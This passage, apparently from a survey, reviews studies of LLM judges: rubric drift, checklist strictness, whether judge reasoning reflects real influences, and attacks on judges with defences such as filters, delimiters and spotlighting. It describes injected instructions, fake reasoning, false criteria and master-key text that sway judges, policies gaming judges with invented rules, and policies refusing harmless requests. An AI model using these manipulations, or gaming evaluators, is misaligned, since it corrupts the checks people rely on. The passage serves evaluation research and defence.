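The edited-rubric policies lost to the original-rubric policies even on the benchmark data, where the two rubrics were about equally accurate. Equally accurate rubrics can still produce different labels. In the invented example, half of the 20 labels are right under either rubric, but one set teaches the policy to write detailed answers and the other teaches it to be brief. In the published cases, edited-rubric policies gave one-word answers to questions that needed a short explanation and refused harmless requests. Separate reward models, as well as DeepSeek-V3, preferred the original-rubric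 policies.

### What makes a checklist strict

A rubric can also go wrong when everyone is trying to improve it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied checklists of yes/no questions, where an answer normally passes only if the judge says yes to every question. They first asked what makes a judge using such a checklist strict.

In their main task, an agent inspects an invented company's cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. The researchers wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with a planted flaw, such as a missed or invented weakness. They compared six hand-written checks per system with twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5. The first three columns show the share of correct reports that the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed when it received the same checks in different forms.

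| Checks | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 | Checklist, range across three Claude judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.8–100% |
| Written by Opus | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0–4.2% |

Both sets of checks caught every flaw. Opus's checks failed the correct reports mostly because those checks required things the task did not, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. The form of the rubric and the choice of judge made little difference.

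How the checks were combined mattered a great deal. If an answer must pass all ten checks, and each check wrongly fails 5% of correct answers independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct answers pass, even though each check looks reasonable on its own. With another set of checks by Opus, three rounds of rewording left the share of correct reports passed at 5.6%, but allowing one "no" raised it to 69.4%.

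Sunkavalli's judges differed widely in strictness on the same essay rubric, which seems to contradict this. But those judges scored essays on a scale, and a narrow yes/no question leaves less room for a judge's own standard. Asgari and colleagues saw a similar spread when they used a general scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with top scores. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All their judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might disagree more on the checklists.

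The form of the rubric mattered more on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people labelled whether answers were faithful to their sources. With ten general checks, the judge passed 41.2% of faithful answers when the checks were written as a checklist and 75.0% when they were written as a paragraph. A checklist makes a judge fail an answer for one borderline inference that it could overlook when reading a paragraph.

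Ordinary accuracy can also hide this kind of strictness. The Opus checks that passed only 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89% on a test set where 90% of reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set.

### Credit and blame for each check

To find out which checks cause answers to fail, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among the players who produced it. The method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Here the players are the checks and the result is a failed answer. In any order, the first check with a "no" fails the answer, and later checks change nothing. If F is the set of checks with a "no", each check in F is the first of them equally often, so its Shapley value is 1/|F|. Every other check gets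 0.

A share in failing a flawed answer counts as credit, and a share in failing a correct one counts as blame. The paper illustrates this with four checks:

| Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, fails A | 1 | | | |
| Flawed, fails A and B | ½ | ½ | | |
| Flawed, fails B, C and D | | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Correct, fails D | | | | 1 (blame) |

Check A must stay, because only A catches the first answer. Deleting D loses no catches and lets the correct answer pass. The developer could also delete either B or C, but has to recalculate each check's credit after every deletion, because each deletion changes how much depends on the remaining checks. A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled examples may not include the flaw it guards against.

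### When a model reviews the rubric

Asgari and colleagues then asked Claude models to review the checklists for ambiguity and gaps, four rounds in a row, without any human labels. The original hand-written checklists passed 97.2% of correct reports. After the four rounds, that fell to 5.6% in one run with Opus and 11.1% in another, 5.6% with Haiku, and 63.9% with Sonnet. The models had mainly added requirements for advice on fixing the weaknesses. They were told to look for gaps, so it isn't surprising that they added items, but they weren't told to require this advice.

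The opposite error appeared with a checklist that Opus had drafted and then revised after seeing 36 reports with human-style pass or fail labels. The revision raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to over 80%. It made advice optional and added an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. To test that check, the researchers added a weakness that the checklist's author hadn't planned for. The checklist initially caught every report that omitted this weakness. After four rounds of review by Opus, it caught 25.0% or 8.3% of them, depending on the run.

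Opus mostly deleted the open-ended check, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. Sonnet replaced it with a fixed list of items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question. Missing context helps explain these changes. The review prompt didn't include the additional weaknesses or the labels that had led to the check, so the check seemed to have no purpose.

In all their reviews of the security checklists, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped fail a correct one. The drift still occurred when the number of checks was fixed. Limiting the models to deleting or merging checks prevented the drift on the security task but lowered the share of consistent summaries passed from 78.4% to 70.6% on SummEdits, a second dataset with human labels.

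On RAGTruth, the checklist had been fitted to labels and allowed minor imprecision and light inference. Opus removed some of that leeway in one round of review, and the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 71.4% to 46.4%. On the security task, having the model write its own test cases didn't help, because it wrote them to the same mistaken standard as the checklist. The judge agreed with the model's intended verdicts on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the checklist still failed 94% of the correct reports in the real data.

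### Gates for rubric changes

Asgari and colleagues propose that a rubric edit, like a software change, should have to pass a gate before it takes effect. They tested four gates on the ten series of security-checklist revisions that allowed edits beyond deleting and merging.

| Gate | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Rejects a whole revision if results on labelled reports get noticeably worse | Kept the original in 9 of 10 series, but let one fall from 95.8% to 70.8% of correct reports passed |
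| Provenance | Protects checks that came from people or labels, and blocks new checks that fail most reports | Protected the open-ended check, but let through some new checks that failed a minority of reports |
| Shapley | Protects checks with a unique catch, and blocks changes that fail more correct reports | Limited added strictness, but catches of unplanned omissions fell to 25–50% |
| Shapley and provenance | Applies both sets of rules | Stayed within 5 points of the starting quality in 9 of 10 series |

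The Shapley gate failed to protect the open-ended check because each system had only one labelled report with an unplanned omission. The researchers withheld a report's own label when scoring it, so no evidence remained that the check was useful. The combined gate failed once, when the software misclassified a rewrite as a new check. On SummEdits, the combined gate recovered only about half of the loss, partly because it protected only whole checks, while the lessons from the labels were in clauses within them.

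Nearly all of these revisions were harmful, so a gate that rejected everything would have done very well. The tests provide much less evidence about whether a gate lets good revisions through. In one series on RAGTruth, the Shapley gate accepted rewrites that led the judge to pass 85.7% of faithful answers, up from 71.4%, and to catch slightly more unfaithful ones. The combined gate blocked those rewrites because they changed protected checks.

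### Telling a revision from drift

Blocking every change to a rubric would also stop people from correcting their own standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024), nine software practitioners graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out which criteria they wanted. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. The researchers named this criteria drift.

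Changing "all" to "most" could mean that the participants had learned what they needed, or that they had lowered their standard to suit the model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its own participants, whose attention may have narrowed to what was in the outputs in front of them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a small study of a scoring tool, the criteria seemed more stable. One participant added the patient's age to a criterion on blood loss, which is more serious in children, but participants made few such additions and then treated the criteria as fixed reference points.

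A rubric can also become outdated even if nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less and less with the intended human policy because the users, the rules or the cases have changed.

The wording of an edit often doesn't show whether it is a revision or drift. Adding a patient's age and adding advice on security weaknesses both look like filling a gap, but a person decided that age mattered, whereas a model added the security advice even though the reports' labels didn't require it. To track this, a developer can record the reason for each change and who approved it, then regrade old cases and show the changed verdicts to the person responsible for the standard. If that person endorses the new verdicts, the edit is a revision, though it may still be a bad one. Shankar and colleagues also recommend regrading, and compare it to teachers updating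 a marking scheme partway through a stack of papers.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know that the judge has changed, for instance when a colleague edits its prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Changes in the product under evaluation can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. When Li introduced a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. However, it tracks the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, so it can miss an edit whose effects cancel out.

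Replacing the judge model while keeping the rubric fixed can cause similar problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. When it replaced its predecessor, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. It was only moderately more lenient on average, and it still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal.

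Old cases can't reveal a gap in the rubric that none of them tests. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu look for such gaps by damaging answers while leaving the rubric unchanged. On HealthBench and WildBench, a set of general user requests, scores fell sharply when the researchers reversed the meaning of sentences. Irrelevant additions mattered much less, and often had to affect over 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. Scoring the same damaged answers with the old and new rubrics would show whether an edit handles padding better. The edit may have little effect, since Bagaria and colleagues found that even reversing a criterion often left the verdict unchanged.

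## Does more reasoning help, and can the justification serve as a check?

Developers ask judges to reason because it might improve the verdict and because it gives people a justification to check. Reasoning can improve verdicts without providing a reliable check on them, because a judge can reach good verdicts and still leave out of its justification whatever swayed it.

### Judges with reasoning on and off

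*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, from September 2025, compared small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) that can either answer directly or write a chain of thought first. The models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories, and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy.

| Category | No reasoning | No reasoning, with a rubric | Reasoning |
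|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Giving the non-reasoning judge seven labelled examples raised it by only 4.5 points and took about eight times as much. On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning. The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests, and a judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning longer. Reasoning also did little for the 0.6B model on safety and difficult chat, where the model scored below 50% with or without reasoning.

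Only the 4B model was tested for bias. The tests swapped the answers, padded the worse one, or added a remark, such as that 90% of people preferred one assistant or that it volunteered at an animal shelter. Averaged over six such tests, consistency was about 91% with reasoning and 85% without. The gap was widest for padding, at 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

How much reasoning helps depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding, but on safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes made judgements worse. In individual cases, it helped when the judge had to verify something step by step and was redundant when the better answer was obvious. It made judgements worse when the judge widened the question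 and brought in irrelevant considerations.

Both studies used small models, and stronger judges may need written reasoning less. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* removed the explanations, many weaker judges became much less consistent on hard items, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

### When the reasoning comes from the candidate

Giving a judge more reasoning to read is different from having it reason more itself. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), judges decided whether an answer was correct, with or without seeing the chain of thought that had produced it, and wrote no reasoning of their own.

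In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 116 right. Tu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all 500 answers. The table converts their figures into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
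| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The chains led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the chains to find mistakes, but they also rejected many more right answers, perhaps because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% only because most of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would fall from 81% to 74% at the same error rates.

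A weak judge can also look accurate when most of the answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 94% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B was given the reasoning, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted 99% of the answers.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning chains, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Judges also reacted to how well a chain read. Adding four true but irrelevant facts to the start of each chain cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Adding the same facts at the end cut it only to 39.2%.

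Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found something similar in reward models, which score answers for training. Removing the problem statement barely changed the scores, but disrupting the flow of the solution or altering its numbers changed them a lot.

### Why the results conflict

The evidence from earlier sections is also mixed. Reasoning almost eliminated rule-breaking on TradeoffBench, and in the study by Feuer and colleagues it made overall verdicts follow the criterion scores more closely. But in THEATER, a brief false endorsement swayed reasoning models as easily as ordinary ones, and asking one judge to reason first made it accept more master keys. A reasoning judge also accepted the invented usage policy.

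Reasoning may help mainly when the judge has what it needs to check the answer, which would explain much of this. The TradeoffBench prompt listed who had won each criterion, and a judge can check a maths solution line by line. If the verdict depends on a fact the judge doesn't know or a policy it hasn't been given, the chain of thought has to start from an assumption, and the candidate's own claim is the easiest one to adopt.

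Judges can fail to use the evidence they have. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, found that verdicts depended far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. Judges also accepted master keys even though they had the reference answer.

Bias tests also expose the judge only to distractions that researchers chose in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps trying new ones. The same judge can therefore resist a false claim about majority opinion and still reward a rule the policy invented after a thousand training steps. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments with different judges. It doesn't imply that reasoning made judges easier to exploit in training, since the non-reasoning judges in that study were exploited too.

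### Reasons before or after the verdict

In the 2023 experiment with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, asking for the reasons first made both judges more accurate. A larger comparison, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), complicates the case for doing so. Its judges decided whether an answer met a criterion, and wrote their critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Small policies then trained on the resulting rewards, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to medical and scientific questions.

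Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. These included all eight settings with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, but only four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. The order may matter less for gpt-oss-20b because, as a reasoning model, it can think before writing either part.

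Many of the differences were tiny. Verdict-first judges were also more lenient, recognising more of the criteria an answer met but catching fewer of those it missed. The labels for this comparison came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so mistakes those models shared would go unnoticed.

Critiques written after the verdict also agreed with it more often in seven of eight comparisons. That doesn't make them a better check, because they can't have influenced the verdict.

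In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that asking for an assessment by criteria can also make judges more easily swayed by padding. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of the same summary. Padding one paraphrase moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it when the judge simply chose, and 9% to 14% when the prompt named four criteria. However, the published version of the criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have reasoned before choosing.

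Under a stricter procedure, the judge had to write notes with quotations, then score from those notes without changing them. Padding then changed at most 2% of verdicts. The judge also declared far more ties, which was usually correct for paraphrases but would be less useful if one summary were better. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

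Even a judge that reasons before its verdict may not mention what influenced it. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this by telling judges what would happen to the model they were assessing. Three judges labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The other three each gave a different consequence, which was that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

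The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight was 9.8 percentage points. The reasoning judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the prompt about release, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. The abstract associates this drop with threats of retraining and decommissioning, but on the same responses the threat of retraining lowered the rate by 7.1 points and the threat of decommissioning by 2.3.

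The headline figure makes the effect look much more consistent than it was. On WildGuard, another safety benchmark, the prompt about release made the same judge stricter on all four types of response. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6. The reasoning judge's settings also let its verdicts vary randomly between runs, so some of the changes are noise.

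Some of the leniency was correct. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of clearly safe HarmBench responses under the neutral prompt and 7.3% under each of the other prompts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also found that safety judges kept most of their verdicts when given new or distracting context.

Gupta and colleagues claim that their one reasoning judge never mentioned the consequences in its chains of thought. They searched the chains for keywords and report no match in 4,560 judgments, though their full results table covers only about 3,460 of those. The keywords include ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by accident in thousands of chains about harmful content, so the search may have missed some of the text. Also, most verdicts didn't change, so there was no influence to mention in most of the chains.

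*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of influences that judges don't mention. The researchers added false labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels, so any systematic change in the judge's choice came from the labels. One pair of labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. The tests used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

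| Judge | Shift towards the "2025" answer, factual | Reasons mention the date, factual | Reasons mention the date, creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 points | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 5% |

The date still influenced Gemma and Qwen when they mentioned it. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the date. These are older models, and they had to state their choice before giving a short reason, so the results concern explanations written after the choice. They still show that a reader who looks for an admission of bias will usually find none.

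### Does changing the reasons change the verdict?

The most direct way to test whether reasons determine a verdict is to edit them. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) did this with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on a fact-checking task. A diffusion model can fill in missing words in any order, so the researchers could hold one part of its output constant and let it write the rest.

They first forced LLaDA to give the wrong verdict. In 44% of cases, it wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. They then supplied a justification and left only the verdict blank. The verdict depended strongly on the justification supplied: LLaDA was 97.1% accurate with good reference justifications and 57.3% accurate with corrupted ones from the first experiment.

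When LLaDA wrote both the verdict and the justification, it settled on the verdict within the first few steps and wrote the justification afterwards. An attacker who controls the justification can change the verdict even if, in an ordinary case, the justification is mostly written to fit a decision already made. The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary judges, which write from left to right.

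Tapwal and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the reasons change but the verdict doesn't. They falsely labeled the summaries as coming from a language model or from older software. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation usually changed. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations adopted wording that fit the label, compared with at most 10% for three of the other judges.

It is hard to tell how much the explanations changed overall. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by their formula two unrelated texts would normally be closer than that. The experiment is better evidence that a judge can give different reasons for the same verdict than of how much those reasons differ.

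### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges can also choose the right answer for reasons that a person would reject. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real goals. They had 19 models pick the better of two answers and list their reasons, then compared these with the reasons of human experts. Their measure, rationale consistency, is

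RC = (1/N) Σ (S_k / H_k)

where N is the number of cases, H_k is the number of human reasons in case k, and S_k is the total score for matches between those and the model's reasons. Each reason can match only one other, so a model can't earn several matches with a single vague remark.

In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred answer B for four reasons, including that answer A left out the game's name and exceeded 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose B, but o3 gave three of the four reasons (a score of 75%) and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited as strengths B's emoji and its heading, which said that the advertisements were under 100 characters. It didn't check their length, so it might have chosen an answer with the same heading even if the advertisements were too long.

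Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. A valid reason that the experts hadn't listed earned nothing, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons were bad.

Training a judge only to pick the right winner can make this worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rationale consistency declined under such training, and that also rewarding good reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. In 2024, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* had reported that a judge's reasons agreed less with its verdicts as those verdicts became more accurate.

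*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how useful reading a judge's reasons could be. It reports that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and that 30% of the right verdicts and all of the wrong ones have flawed critiques. A reader who spots every flaw would question 24 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones. The other 56 verdicts would all be right, so a sound critique would be strong evidence that the verdict is right. A flawed critique would leave the reader unsure, since more than half of the questioned verdicts would also be right.

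Real readers will do worse without a human critique for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues identified flawed critiques by comparing them with a human critique that already argued for the right answer, so a critique defending the wrong answer could hardly match it. In a small test on 49 critiques, they also asked language models to spot the flawed ones without the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time, GPT-5-mini 49.0% and GPT-4o-mini 26.5%, compared with 93.9% for the best method that used a human critique. The test used models as readers, and people with expert knowledge might do better.

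### What a reader can check

A justification is most useful as a list of claims to verify. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a method for diagnosing judges, gives credit to a rationale only if it names a specific, substantive difference between two answers. Calling one answer "more complete" earns no credit. A reader can check a specific claim against the evidence, for example by counting the characters in the advertisement, or by opening the agent's record and seeing that it clicked on 31 March.

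The reader can also compare the justification with the rubric to spot a missing criterion, a rule that the rubric doesn't contain or a score that doesn't follow from the stated reasons. This check would expose the invented usage policy, provided the reader looked for the policy instead of trusting the judge's account of it.

Neither check shows what caused the verdict. If a judge preferred an answer because of its date and then correctly praised its detail, every sentence in the justification could be true and the real cause would still be missing. To find the cause, someone has to change the suspected influence and run the judge again, as Marioriyad and colleagues did when they swapped the labels. The justification can suggest what to change, but it may omit the most important influence.

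## Which designs limit what a candidate can do to the judge?

A developer can filter candidates before the judge reads them, mark them as untrusted text, withhold parts of them, check their claims against other evidence, retrain the judge or combine several judges. Each design stops only some kinds of manipulation, and most make the judge worse at assessing honest candidates.

### How RobustJudge measures an attack

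*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* introduced RobustJudge in 2025, a framework for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its latest version covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The attacker can change only the submitted answer and can't see the competing one. The researchers had a small model write deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, from translation to mathematics, and checked by hand that the answers were poor.

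Eight of the attacks are simple edits, such as inserting an instruction, adding fake reasoning or submitting nothing. The other seven use automated search to find text that raises the score. In the main test, on translation, the Combined Attack, which joins several of the simple edits, did best against all four judges. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored the poor answer alone and 51.1% when the judge compared it with a reference answer. The automated searches did worse, but each had a fixed budget, and some developed their text on a model other than the judge.

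The 94.6% may overstate how often the judge's score rose. RobustJudge counts an attack on a single answer as successful if

0.1 × (s′ − s) − (q′ − q) > 0

where s and s′ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and q and q′ are automatic measures of the answer's quality from 0 to 1. Suppose that the added text lowers the quality measure from 0.40 to 0.38 and the judge gives a 3 both times. The result is 0.02, so the attack counts as a success although the score never moved. Any tiny increase counts too. GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8% across seven attacks, but the average value of the expression was only 0.118, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 10.

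The pairwise rate has a different weakness, because it counts every failure to choose the reference answer, even those the judge would have made without an attack. Still, the poor answer won 62% to 74% of the time on summarising text, summarising code and writing code, but only 28% to 31% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where a judge has more to check. Attacks also succeeded less often when the judge chose among more answers, with the sharpest drop from two answers to three.

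### Filters and their false alarms

RobustJudge tested eight defences on translation. Three are filters that block suspicious answers. The first blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The second applies the same check section by section, and the third asks a language model whether the answer is an attack. The other five defences change the text or the prompt. Re-tokenisation splits words into unusual tokens, which can break up an attack string. Delimiters mark where the answer begins and ends, a "sandwich" prompt repeats the task after the answer, and an added instruction warns the judge. The last defence uses StruQ's separate formatting for trusted and untrusted text, without the training that normally goes with it.

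For filters, "normal function" in the table is the share of honest answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how little the judge's scores for honest answers change.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter, by section | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model filter | 27.3% | 66.7% |
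| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning instruction | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| StruQ-style formatting | 59.8%, down from 66.3% in its own baseline | 84.1% |

The paper concludes that the language-model filter offers the best balance, but a judge with no defence does slightly better on the paper's combined measure. This measure averages the attacks that succeed and the normal function lost, so lower is better. The filter gets (27.3 + 33.3) / 2 = 30.3, the lowest of the eight defences, while the same formula gives (59.7 + 0) / 2 = 29.9 for a judge with no defence.

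Equal weights are unsuitable when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers contain an attack, the language-model filter prevents about 3 successful attacks and blocks about 330 honest answers. A developer could send the blocked answers to human reviewers instead of rejecting them, but the reviewers would then have to assess about a third of all answers. The share of honest answers the filter let through also varied widely across the six translation directions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

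False alarms also depend on the kind of text. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven off-the-shelf filters on legal contracts and found none fit for use. The first version of the ProtectAI filter flagged 0.59% of clean contracts, and the second flagged 60.61%. Legal language is full of orders and overriding clauses, which a filter trained on other text may mistake for an attack. General language models spotted realistic attacks better than the filters did, and cheap models were good enough for the task.

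A perplexity filter strict enough to block the attack text that a policy can stumble on during training would also block ordinary prose. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that such text has a perplexity between 1 and 100, whereas attack strings from gradient searches have perplexities between a million and 100 million. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that attackers can adapt to get past published filters, which sometimes damage honest text too.

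### Why marking the candidate misses false criteria

In RobustJudge, delimiters, the sandwich prompt and the warning had no measurable effect on attacks. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites better results for spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, though an attacker who learns a fixed mark can imitate it.

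These defences are designed for attacks that arrive as instructions. DataSentinel, a detector described in the same paper, plants its own instruction and flags any input that stops the model from following it. Suppose the planted instruction is to repeat a code word after reading an email. If the email contains an instruction to do something else, the model may omit the code word, which reveals the attack. If the email instead contains a false notice that spam always has a link, the model can repeat the code word and then misclassify the email. The detector misses this attack because it looks for a changed goal, and the model's goal hasn't changed. For the same reason, criteria injection remained nearly as successful against the prompt-based defences that Liu, Tang and Tung tested.

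Marking the false notice as data doesn't solve this either. The model has to read the email to classify it, and the mark doesn't indicate which statements in the email to believe. But false claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments falsely claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

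Liu, Tang and Tung suggest monitoring the model's attention instead of its goal, using a Focus Score that estimates how much the model attends to its original instruction as it processes the input. Criteria injection lowered the score on all three of their tasks, though less than commands did. The scores still distinguished clean inputs from attacked ones as groups, but this comparison doesn't give the error rate of a working detector. Calculating the score also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial judge don't have.

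### The prompt template and the choice of model

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than a deliberate defence. RobustJudge compared three common templates for pairwise judging. Under an attack that uses text falsely indicating that the judge's task is already over, Mistral-7B failed to choose the reference translation 37.5% of the time with a plain template and 96.3% with the one from Arena-Hard. Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate was 6.7% with the plain template and 73.3% with one from Google.

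The researchers then divided the templates into six parts, including the judge's role, the criteria and whether the judge writes its own answer first. They changed one part at a time and kept the version that best resisted the attack. Mistral-7B's average failure rate over three attacks was 17.5% with the resulting template and 61.7% with Arena-Hard's. The researchers say the new template consistently outperforms the existing ones, but OpenChat-3.5, the model used in the search, failed more often with it (6.1%) than with Arena-Hard's (2.1%). The safest template may therefore depend on which model is the judge.

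Using a model specially trained to judge didn't reliably protect against attacks. Attack success rates averaged 75.6% for general models and 75.5% for judging models, and attacks shifted the judging models' scores about twice as much. JudgeLM-13B, a judging model, had the lowest average of any model at 62.3%, but its rate for individual attacks ranged from 27% to 96%.

RobustJudge also tested PAI-Judge, a deployed system that Alibaba Cloud offers in a standard and a Plus version. Both score an answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria and overall. Six standard attacks barely changed the scores, and a search tailored to the service did not reliably raise them. The researchers then added irrelevant, repetitive text to the answer from that search without correcting its mistakes. The scores rose and fell erratically as the text grew longer. The standard version's overall score ranged from about 4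 to 8, while the Plus version's was about 1 at two lengths and about 8 at 2,000 characters.

This test used a single answer, so it can't show how common the weakness is. An attacker who can submit many versions could still exploit such erratic scores by keeping the length that scores best. RobustJudge did not test attackers who know which defence they face, so the attack success rates it reports for defended judges may be too low.

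### Withholding text by its source

Hiding an agent's reasoning from the judge stops the agent from using it to mislead the judge, but *Gaming the Judge* found that judges then miss more real successes. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) proposes withholding text according to who wrote it.

A November 2026 paper studies manipulation that leaves the facts unchanged. Its main target was Jev, a commercial judge that writes no reasons. Each case had a fixed record, to which the attacker could add up to ten comments labeled as external. One language model wrote comments meant to cause a wrong decision. A second model rejected any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, ordered an answer or claimed authority. The remaining comments could reinterpret a fact, add a step of reasoning, reframe the criterion or make a wrong answer seem better supported.

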